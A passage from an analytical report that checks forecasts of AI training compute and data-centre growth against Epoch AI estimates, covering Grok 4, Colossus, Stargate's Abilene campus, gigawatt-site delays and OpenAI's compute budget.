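| 35% throughout, as in Meta's run | 3.1e26 |
| Half at 35%, half at 15% for reinforcement learning | 2.2e26 |

Epoch AI may have revised one of its figures without updating the other, or xAI may have trained with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the implied utilisation to 29%. Until xAI publishes more, a range of 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP is fairer than a single number. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's statements are often vague.

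Epoch AI estimated the cost at $490 million using two methods, one based on rental prices and the other on electricity plus wear on purchased chips. The matching results make the cost look more certain than it is. Both methods depend on the same estimate of how long the chips ran, so their agreement does not confirm the number of hours.

Colossus could have delivered about 1.1 billion H100-hours in the ten months between the completion of its first phase and Grok 4's release. Grok 4 used less than a quarter of that, so although xAI could put most of its chips on one model at a time, it did not do so for the whole period.

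Even at 5e26 FLOP, Grok 4 used a twelfth of the 6e27 ceiling Epoch AI had calculated for 2024's H100s. It used half of Dean's 1e27 for October 2024 to May 2025, although that total covers more than one run. Grok 4 is the largest known training run partly because xAI talked about its training. Epoch AI has little data on other companies' unpublished runs since early 2025, and some of those may have been larger.

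### Why Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user

xAI was the only user of Colossus 1 until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed with SpaceX to rent all of it, more than 220,000 GPUs. The contract also covers part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, at a reduced rate for the first two months, and the agreement runs until May 2029. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site at the beginning of June.

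Anthropic needed the chips because demand for its models had grown faster than its computing power. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX could spare the chips because Colossus 2 already had about twice as much computing power as Colossus 1. SpaceX had also begun to treat its data centres as a business in their own right, and later agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026.

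The change of user can mislead anyone who calculates company shares from Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres. The table gives the current user for every date, so it lists Anthropic as the user of the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Colossus had in September 2024, when xAI was training Grok 3 on them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet was 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so wrongly including Colossus would raise that figure by about half.

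## Did Stargate and the other gigawatt sites arrive on time and at full size?

By 2025 several companies were building sites with a gigawatt or more of facility power, enough to run roughly ten times as many H100-equivalents as the first phase of Colossus. Late that year Epoch AI expected five of them to pass a gigawatt between January and July 2026. All five were late, and only three had passed it by November 2026.

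### From one campus to eight sites

In 2024, press reports described Stargate as a single campus for Microsoft and OpenAI that might need up to 5 gigawatts. In January 2025, President Trump announced a larger programme under the same name. OpenAI and its new partners, chiefly the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, aimed to invest $500 billion and build 10 gigawatts of capacity.

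A capacity forecast based on that goal's $500 billion would be about 1.7 times as high as one based on its 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of facility power typically costs about $30 billion, including the chips. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $300 billion, and $500 billion would buy about 17 gigawatts.

OpenAI named five more American sites in September 2025. A 42neurons newsletter, *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations*, put Oracle's share at 5.5 gigawatts, including Abilene, and SoftBank's at 1.5 gigawatts on two sites within 18 months. Together these made up 7 of the planned 10 gigawatts, with more than $400 billion committed.

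By April 2026, Stargate had seven American sites. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) projected that together they would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts was running then, all of it in Abilene. OpenAI also plans to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to G42, an Emirati technology company. The table combines Epoch AI's June 2026 data on each site with its later figures for Abilene and New Mexico. A dash means those data gave no dated projection.

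| Site | Owner | Latest state | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | About 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 | All eight buildings now count as running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | No chips running in April 2026 | 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027 |
| New Mexico | Oracle | No chips running in February 2026 | 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028 |
| Wisconsin | Oracle | No chips running in February 2026 | – |
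| Michigan | Oracle | No chips running in March 2026 | – |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | No chips running in March 2026 | – |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | No chips running in February 2026 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | No chips running in November 2025 | 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, 2 million in January 2028 |

SoftBank's sites look the least likely to meet their target. OpenAI said Milam County and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, but Epoch AI expects no more than 0.3 gigawatts at Lordstown. Milam County would have to supply the other 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as Abilene, and it had nothing running in March 2026. Lordstown has since banned further data centres, and the Michigan site faces local opposition. Epoch AI still thought in April that the programme had enough time to finish by 2029.

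Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts or so are about an eighth of the 10 gigawatts, 22 months after the announcement.

### Abilene, building by building

The developer Crusoe is building the Abilene campus for Oracle, which owns the chips, and OpenAI, which uses them. It consists of eight similar buildings. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts of facility power for each, and the IT power works out at about 103 megawatts. The campus's growth therefore amounts to a count of finished buildings:

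| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Buildings running | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2025 | 0 | 0 MW | 0 | 0 GW |
| 26 September 2025 | 130,000 | 105 MW | 1 | 0.15 GW |
| 24 December 2025 | 250,000 | 211 MW | 2 | 0.29 GW |
| 23 May 2026 | 510,000 | 412 MW | 4 | 0.59 GW |
| 1 November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 8 | 1.18 GW |

The last row has the weakest evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its analysts moved the expected opening of buildings 7 and 8 from July to November 2026 in April. In June they projected 1 million H100-equivalents for 1 November, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now gives that size from the same date. The date is probably still the projection, since an observed date would be unlikely to match it exactly. When four buildings were running, Epoch AI described the other four as roofed, with workers still fitting them out. Its November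 ranking counts all 824 megawatts as operational, but the buildings may have started some weeks earlier or later.

Epoch AI has also had to push back earlier dates. In November 2025 it thought the first two buildings had probably been fully operational on 26 September, but its current data show only one running then. It expected about 600 megawatts of facility power by 1 April 2026, until an Oracle post implied that only 200 megawatts of IT power was running on 22 April. A late-March Associated Press story, which Fortune (2026) and Newsday carried, is consistent with Oracle's figure. It reported that Crusoe had completed two buildings and was due to complete the other six by the end of the year.

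### Why Microsoft has the Abilene expansion

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to add about 600 megawatts next to the eight buildings at Abilene, but OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had dropped the plan. Bloomberg reported that financing talks had stalled and OpenAI's needs had changed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Oracle called reports of delays at Abilene inaccurate.

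Within weeks Crusoe found another customer, Microsoft, and on 27 March it announced that it would build two buildings and a power plant for the company on the adjoining land. The Decoder gives the capacity as roughly 700 megawatts. w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) gives 900 megawatts, which would bring the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts. Both figures may describe the same buildings, with 700 megawatts as the IT power and 900 as the facility power, which is typically about 1.3 times higher than IT power alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Microsoft's first building would start operating in September 2027 and that the two together would hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027.

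Counting all 2.1 gigawatts at Abilene as Stargate would overstate OpenAI's capacity there by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the only user of the Abilene expansion. Confusion is more likely because Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider and still owns about 27% of it, and Epoch AI lists both companies as users of Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin.

### Five forecast dates for a gigawatt

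In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025), Epoch AI forecast that Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic would reach a gigawatt in January 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Epoch AI called Fayetteville a borderline case.

The gigawatt in that forecast is facility power, whereas Epoch AI's current rankings use IT power. Whether Abilene has reached a gigawatt depends on which measure is used. It has 824 megawatts of IT power, which is 0.99 to 1.15 gigawatts of facility power using Epoch AI's usual multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch AI's building-by-building estimate is 1.18 gigawatts.

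The next table converts every site to facility power, using a factor of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, a factor of 1.4 for xAI, and 147 megawatts per building for Abilene. The error ratio is one gigawatt divided by the site's estimated facility power in the month when Epoch AI forecast that it would reach one gigawatt.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date reached | Months late | Power in the forecast month | Error ratio |
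|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 | 0.75 GW | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | 0.33 GW | 3.0 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | Not reached by November 2026 | 8 or more | 0.39 GW | 2.6 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 | 0.44 GW | 2.3 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 | 0.59 GW | 1.7 |

These are large misses for a forecast that looked only two to eight months ahead. Colossus 2 was four months late on a forecast made about three months in advance. The combined total was closer to the forecast, because some sites grew well past a gigawatt. At the end of July 2026, when all five sites should have had at least 1 gigawatt each, they had about 4.2 gigawatts in total, an error ratio of about 1.2. This assumes that Fayetteville's second half started in June as projected.

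The choice of multiplier barely affects the result. With 1.3 for every site, only Prometheus's date moves, from July to April 2027.

#### Why the sites were late

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, had buildings before it had power. To save time, Meta put many of its chips in large weatherproof tents, and it planned gas-fired plants to supply them. Infrared drone footage from 31 August 2026 showed warm roof vents on only four of the six tents in one group. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the adjacent plant was running. The twelve tents further north looked finished but had no power plant to supply them. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site had 471 megawatts of IT power on that date. Epoch AI projected 676 megawatts for the end of November and doesn't expect the last six tents to start until mid-2028, when another gas plant should be ready.

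Economy Middle East reported that Mark Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 to bring Prometheus online in 2026 at 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI projected that the site would end 2026 with about 0.8 gigawatts of facility power.

Part of the gap at Prometheus comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026 an industry expert told its analysts that five of Meta's ordinary data centres on the site, and one of the tents, were not for AI. Epoch AI removed them, which reduced the projected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1 million H100-equivalents. The forecast of a gigawatt by May 2026 may have included those buildings.

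Fayetteville, which Epoch AI now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, seems to have fallen short more on size than on timing. Its two halves total 636 megawatts of IT power, which is about 0.76 gigawatts of facility power, or 0.89 with the higher multiplier. Epoch AI's June data showed no later expansion. Unless Microsoft adds buildings, the site will stay below one gigawatt, a size Epoch AI had called borderline.

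xAI planned to take Colossus 2 from clearing land to a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest schedule of any site in Epoch AI's data. The slowest site needed 3.6 years. Colossus 2 took somewhat under 16 months. Its capacity stayed at 239 megawatts of IT power from October 2025 into the following spring, while workers installed cooling equipment for the next chips, and then quadrupled between early April and mid-June.

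Colossus 2's chip count has come closer to the forecast than its power did. Epoch AI had expected it to be the most powerful data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It had 1.1 million from June, and Epoch AI still listed that number in early November. Epoch AI's newest figures are 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power. If that late increase holds up, the site reached the forecast size within 2026, with an error ratio of 0.95.

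#### Could the delays be measurement error?

Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of 1.4 for IT power. For sites that have held the record for size, it gives a factor of 1.3 for computing power and three months for opening dates. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. It expects all these margins to hold about 80% of the time. New Carlisle's two-month error is within the margin for opening dates, and Abilene's four-month error could be. The error ratios of 2.3 to 3.0 at the other three sites are well outside the margins.

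Random errors would have made some sites look early as well as late, but none looks early. The method is slightly biased towards finding delays, though. Epoch AI's forecast dates are optimistic because they mark the earliest point at which it expects a site to pass the threshold. It then dates the actual crossing from the first image or document that confirms it, which can be weeks after the event. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt between 9 February and 23 March, and Colossus 2 between 6 April and 15 June. Even the earliest date in each range is later than the forecast for that site.

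Another reason for caution is that Epoch AI made both the forecast and the estimates used to test it, and has revised the estimates heavily. In June 2026 it listed Prometheus as the world's largest data centre, with 760,000 H100-equivalents on 28 May. By October, after using the infrared video, it had cut the May estimate to 419,000. The first figure was 1.8 times the second, a bigger error than the stated margin for the largest data centre allows. The June projection for the end of August, 840,000, was 1.6 times the later estimate of 536,000. The figures for Colossus 2 are more reliable because they are partly based on a filing by its owner, SpaceX, that gives chip counts and power.

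### Was Aschenbrenner's forecast behind schedule in June 2025?

Aschenbrenner's path from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1 million in 2026 passes through about 300,000 in June 2025, which seemed much too high at the time. The largest clusters that companies had disclosed were Meta's, with more than 100,000 H100s, and Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs, and the largest verifiable jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 GPUs. By these figures, the forecast was two to three times too high compared with the largest jobs and 1.5 times too high compared with all of Colossus.

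Epoch AI, drawing on its satellite work, now estimates that New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June 2025, with 398 megawatts of IT power. By that estimate, Aschenbrenner's forecast was almost exactly on time. This weakens the earlier inference, reasonable at the time, that companies had enough chips but could not yet power, cool and connect them in one place.

The two assessments disagree mostly because they measure different things. Aschenbrenner was forecasting jobs and clusters, and a site may not be a single cluster or run a single job. Epoch AI doesn't claim that New Carlisle's buildings formed one network that month, let alone that Anthropic trained a single model on all of them. But counting only verified jobs will nearly always underestimate what exists, because developers rarely say how many chips a job uses.

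The type of chip also mattered, because observers who followed Nvidia's deliveries and its customers' announcements had no reason to look at New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The site needed several hundred thousand of them to match 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI did not publish its database of satellite estimates until that November, so a check in June could not have used it.

The two figures are fair lower and upper bounds on the size of the largest cluster in June 2025, so Aschenbrenner's error ratio for that month is between 1 and 3. Evidence published since then doesn't narrow that range.

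### One million H100-equivalents in 2026

The 2026 milestone is a better test, because Aschenbrenner set it two years in advance. As in 2024, August is the right month for the comparison. Colossus 2 was then the largest site by computing power, but how close he came depends on what counts as a cluster:

| Measure in August 2026 | Forecast | Estimate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest site (Colossus 2) | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.11 million | 0.9 |
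| Computing power of the largest site with one user (New Carlisle) | 1 million | 690,000 | 1.4 |
| Largest group of chips that SpaceX's filing describes separately | 1 million | 280,000 to 560,000 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| IT power of Colossus 2 | 1 GW | 0.95 GW | 1.1 |
| Facility power of Colossus 2 | 1 GW | 1.3 GW | 0.8 |

Aschenbrenner's forecast was very accurate when judged by whole sites. Colossus 2 passed 1 million H100-equivalents about two months before the date his method implies.

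But SpaceX's filing, according to Epoch AI, divides Colossus 2 into a cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors, and a later expansion by at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI counts each processor as one GPU, which fits the stated power of about 1.9 kilowatts per processor. On that count, the first two clusters are each equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the expansion is equivalent to about 560,000 if it is a single cluster. SpaceX may have connected the three, but Epoch AI does not claim that it has.

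The site also had several users by the time it reached full size. Anthropic began renting part of it in June 2026, the month it passed 1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI lists the coding-software company Cursor as another user besides SpaceX's own AI laboratory. Possibly no user had a million H100-equivalents to itself. Abilene was the first site of that size with a single user, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.02 million for 1 November. If its eight buildings work as one cluster, Aschenbrenner's milestone arrived about three months late. Epoch AI expects Abilene to host OpenAI's largest cluster, but that cluster may not fill the campus.

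Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that companies can split a data centre between users and run many jobs on it at once. The next section covers how much of a company's fleet has gone into a single run.

Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. That was too low for Colossus in 2024 but too high by August 2026, because newer chips had brought Colossus 2 down to 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. His figure of one gigawatt for 2026 was about right because actual power per H100-equivalent fell below 1 kilowatt at around that time.

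He also came close on growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to the largest site at each date since August 2024 and found 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with his 3.2. Its uncertainty simulations ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, and the fit includes the Prometheus figures that it later cut. Epoch AI also found that IT power doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year.

Delays in fitting out buildings and connecting power after the chips were made, rather than chip supply, limited the largest sites in 2026. In August, Colossus 2 held about 3% of the year's projected chip output, between the 1 to 2% that Aschenbrenner's figures implied for 2024 and the 10% they implied for 2028.

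### The sites planned for 2027 and 2028

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to grow much beyond Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It projected about 3.5 million H100-equivalents for the campus that the data-centre company QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and a similar number for Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* has since raised the Hyperion projection to 4.1 million, with 1,632 megawatts of IT power, in the first quarter of 2028. Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives about 5 million at the start of that year, which would be about 1.2 times Hyperion's size if the site opens on schedule.

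His figures for August 2028 look harder to reach, especially the one for power. He expected a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents using 10 gigawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site by planned size that Epoch AI tracks, is due to have 2.3 gigawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects of Hyperion, that would support a little under 6 million H100-equivalents.

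In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of the Wisconsin campus to open in March 2026 and the full campus to be finished by September 2027. The first phase opened a month late, in April 2026, and the completion date has moved back by about eight months. When the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, an eight-month delay makes an otherwise accurate forecast 2.2 times too high.

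## How much of a company's computing power went into its largest run?

OpenAI is the best company for testing what share of computing power goes into the largest run, because it disclosed the power capacity of its data centres and the press reported what it spent on computing. These figures suggest that about 40% of OpenAI's chips were working on its largest run of 2024 when that run began. Over the whole year, the run used about a tenth of the company's computing power. In 2025 the company's fleet grew more than fourfold, yet its new flagship model, GPT-5, probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

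### OpenAI's computing budget in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 computing budget, using documents the company showed investors that September. OpenAI put its costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of spending that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI drew the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

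Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, excluding earlier trial runs, for the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's cluster and the length of its run than about how many FLOP it used. OpenAI probably trained it from May to September 2024 at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI estimated the site's size from satellite images and a third party's figures.

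The low and high values in the first three rows below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles. Multiplying from these gives the other rows and the middle column. The FLOP calculation uses the 35% utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run.

| GPT-4.5 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster (H100s) | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run (days) | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
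| H100-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
| FLOP | 1.1e26 | 2.3e26 | 4.9e26 |

The outer columns show the results if every input is wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty about the hours and cost is somewhat narrower. The FLOP count could also be higher than the table shows if OpenAI trained with 8-bit numbers.

Epoch AI attributed about $480 million to all the final training runs, and by the middle estimate GPT-4.5 accounts for four-fifths of it. The other runs were much smaller, with GPT-4o taking between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP. OpenAI built its reasoning models, such as o1, on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and training them took another 1 to 30% of the compute used for those base models.

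Final runs thus took a little under 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget and about 7% of its whole computing budget. The guess about research accounting does not change the R&D share much. That share would be 12% if OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research computing in 2024, and 7% if it was spreading the cost over four years.

The spending figures are less certain, because OpenAI compiled them in September and had to project the fourth quarter. Epoch AI found them plausible. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and a large loss, which fits a computing bill of around $6 billion. The $1.8 billion for inference would leave it a margin of about 50% on that part of its business. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

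### How many chips worked on GPT-4.5?

The 80% that Epoch AI assumed in 2024 refers to the chips in use when a large run begins, so it can't be compared directly with a share of a year's spending. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity allows a closer comparison. Epoch AI converted it into 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it had about 160,000 at the beginning of May 2024, when GPT-4.5's run probably started.

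A cluster of 63,000 H100s was then about 40% of OpenAI's fleet, or 25% and 62% for the low and high cluster sizes. The assumed share of 80% was therefore about twice the actual share, with a range of 1.3 to 3.2 times. OpenAI's share falls between those of Meta, which used 11% of its H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI, which used about 83% of its chips when it began Grok 3.

The cluster's share of OpenAI's fleet also shrank during the run as new chips arrived, falling to about a quarter by mid-September. GPT-4.5 used 185 million of the roughly 1.9 billion H100-hours OpenAI had available in 2024, or about 10%.

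That 10% is higher than GPT-4.5's 6% share of spending. The shares differ because OpenAI's average price works out to about $3.60 an hour ($6.8 billion divided by 1.9 billion hours), while Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 for the run. OpenAI may have paid less than its average price for the GPT-4.5 cluster, the run may have cost more than $390 million, or the fleet may have been larger than its power capacity suggests. In any of these cases, the run took between 5% and 10% of the year's computing.

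### Four meanings of "training"

The 80% and the 40% in the forecasts look like competing estimates of one quantity, but each covers different work over a different period. So do the figures available to test them:

| Figure | Fraction of what | Work that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Epoch AI, 2024) | Chips when a large run begins | The largest run only |
| 40% (Dean, 2025) | Computing power averaged over the year | All pre-training and post-training |
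| 44% (OpenAI's accounts) | Computing spending in 2024 | Whatever OpenAI books as training |
| 7% (Epoch AI, 2025) | Computing spending in 2024 | Final runs of released models |

Dean's 40% is close to the share of spending that OpenAI labelled as training, so he may have been right about how OpenAI classified its work. But that doesn't mean the largest run used anything like 40%, since Epoch AI could attribute only about a sixth of the $3 billion to final runs. The rest must have paid for trial runs, models that OpenAI never released, and other work not itemised in the accounts.

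Dean and Epoch AI nearly agree on how computing power was split between developing models and serving users. Dean's breakdown for 2024 puts 65% into R&D, made up of 40% for training runs, 20% for generating training data, 4% for experiments and 1% for AI systems that help researchers. Epoch AI's figures put the R&D share at 74%. They disagree about how R&D computing power was used. Dean put most of it into training runs and very little into experiments, whereas Epoch AI estimates that about nine-tenths went to everything other than final runs.

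The runs Dean described also add up to less than 40%. He described one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for another two and a half months, which makes 650,000 H100-months. By his estimate, OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, or 3 million H100-months, so these runs used about 22%. The pre-training run alone used 13%, not far from the 10% that GPT-4.5 appears to have used, so his description of the largest run was more accurate than the 40% he used in the forecast.

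### GPT-5 and the forecast runs

OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT model on roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, until GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5's total computing, including experiments, was probably greater, because OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

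Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but a comparison with GPT-4.5 gives an upper limit. If GPT-5's run took fewer than GPT-4.5's 185 million H100-hours, it used less than about 6% of what OpenAI's fleet could supply in the seven months before the release. That would be a smaller share than GPT-4.5's, in a year when the fleet grew faster than ever.

Dean had expected the opposite, with 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 and 4e27 by February 2026. The error ratios below compare these with the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and with the largest published estimate, about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4:

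| Forecast | Against GPT-4.5 (2.3e26) | Against Grok 4 (5e26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 by May 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| 4e27 by February 2026 | 17 | 8 |

Each comparison is biased for or against the forecast. Only about half of Dean's total is pre-training, so comparing pre-training alone would halve the ratios for GPT-4.5. Grok 4's figure already includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, but xAI made Grok 4, and Dean was forecasting a company modelled on OpenAI. Also, GPT-4.5's pre-training probably ended in September 2024, a month before Dean's first period began, and nobody has identified a larger OpenAI run in that period.

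GPT-4.5 better matches the 3e26 FLOP that Dean gave for a single OpenAI pre-training run in 2024. His error ratio for that figure was 1.3, though he was describing a run that had already taken place.

His second forecast missed by much more, and chip supply explains very little of the miss, because OpenAI had nearly as many chips as he expected. If it had used 40% of them for training at the utilisation his forecast implies, it would have performed about 3.3e27 FLOP. A run of 5e26 FLOP would have used 6% of its computing power over the eight months, and a run the size of GPT-4.5 would have used 3%.

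#### The forecasters' own grading

The AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that progress on the quantities the scenario had predicted was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. But it rated growth in computing as "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as the possible exception.

The researchers averaged by category so that computing, which accounted for seven of their 15 numerical predictions, would not dominate the result. When they averaged all the predictions individually, the pace rose to 75% (the median was 84%), which fits their verdict that computing had done better than the other categories.

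The forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had conducted a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they attached "extremely wide uncertainty" to it. Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 for Grok 4 seems to conflict with this guess, because it is about twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. The guess could still hold if GPT-4.5 was near the top of its estimated range or Grok 4 was well below 5e26, and the evidence allows both. The forecasters had predicted that the largest run would quadruple in size between the two periods, but by their own assessment it probably stayed flat.

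A run is also hard to measure when a company keeps updating the same model, because there is no obvious final run. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of one base model, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. The total for GPT-5 could include GPT-4o's pre-training, only the later work, or all the computing ever used on any version of the model.

### Why the largest run stopped growing

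#### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less computation. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. From then on, tripling post-training computation helped at least as much as tripling pre-training computation.

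In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would otherwise spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. (The $200 million is a round number too, and about half of what Epoch AI's own inputs for GPT-4.5 imply.)

This shows that OpenAI could manage with a smaller run, but it doesn't explain why the company did not use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully designed tasks, and experiments on a larger model take longer and cost more. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and users had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

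Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI newsletter Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern.

These are outsiders' inferences about OpenAI's reasons. They fit the sequence of releases, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. But xAI built Grok 4 by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to a large pre-trained model, so the new methods did not force companies to make runs smaller.

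The saving also has a limit. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training computation grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would take eight months to match a pre-training run 100 times its size, and further growth would then increase the total about as fast as pre-training once did. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

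#### Demand from users

OpenAI spent about a quarter of its computing budget on inference in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, as its products reached around a billion users.

Multiplying those shares by the average fleet size gives a rough measure of each use. The H100-equivalents serving users rose eightfold, from about 56,000 to 450,000, while those available for R&D rose nearly threefold, from about 160,000 to 450,000. Serving users therefore took most of the new chips, which helps explain why OpenAI's runs grew more slowly than its fleet. It doesn't explain why the largest run did not grow at all, because GPT-5's run would have been almost three times as large as GPT-4.5's if OpenAI had given it the same fraction of R&D computing power.

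#### Better returns on experiments

The remaining R&D chips must have been doing something else. The strongest evidence that this is normal comes from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what their final runs had cost and compared all three companies:

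| Company | R&D computing costs | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals from the two listings are more reliable than the leaked figures for OpenAI. Much of the difference between MiniMax and the others comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

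Denain and Wu asked whether companies behind the leaders spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, since they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu drew no conclusion from three companies. The figures do show that companies whose budgets differed 35-fold all spent most of them on work other than final runs, but not that experiments brought better returns than a larger run would have. A company might also experiment because it does not yet know how to make a larger run succeed.

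These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs performed about 17% of its R&D FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending. That is still far below the roughly 60% of R&D computing that Dean's breakdown gives to training runs.

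#### Was there a cluster large enough?

By late 2025, the largest sites could easily have repeated GPT-4.5's training run. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated how many such runs the largest site could complete each month, using 16-bit speeds to match GPT-4's training. At 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, that is at least 4e26 FLOP a month. At that rate, GPT-4.5's run would have taken less than three weeks and Grok 4's about five.

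Dean's 4e27 run, however, would have occupied the whole of the largest site for ten months at 4e26 a month, two months more than he allowed. OpenAI did not have that site, and its own campus in Abilene was running only one or two buildings during most of the period. OpenAI could have reached his total only by spreading the training over several sites, as it probably did with post-training. So a shortage of chips does not explain why runs stayed at the size of GPT-4.5, but the size of the available clusters would have kept any single run below Dean's total.

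### The missing figures for 2026

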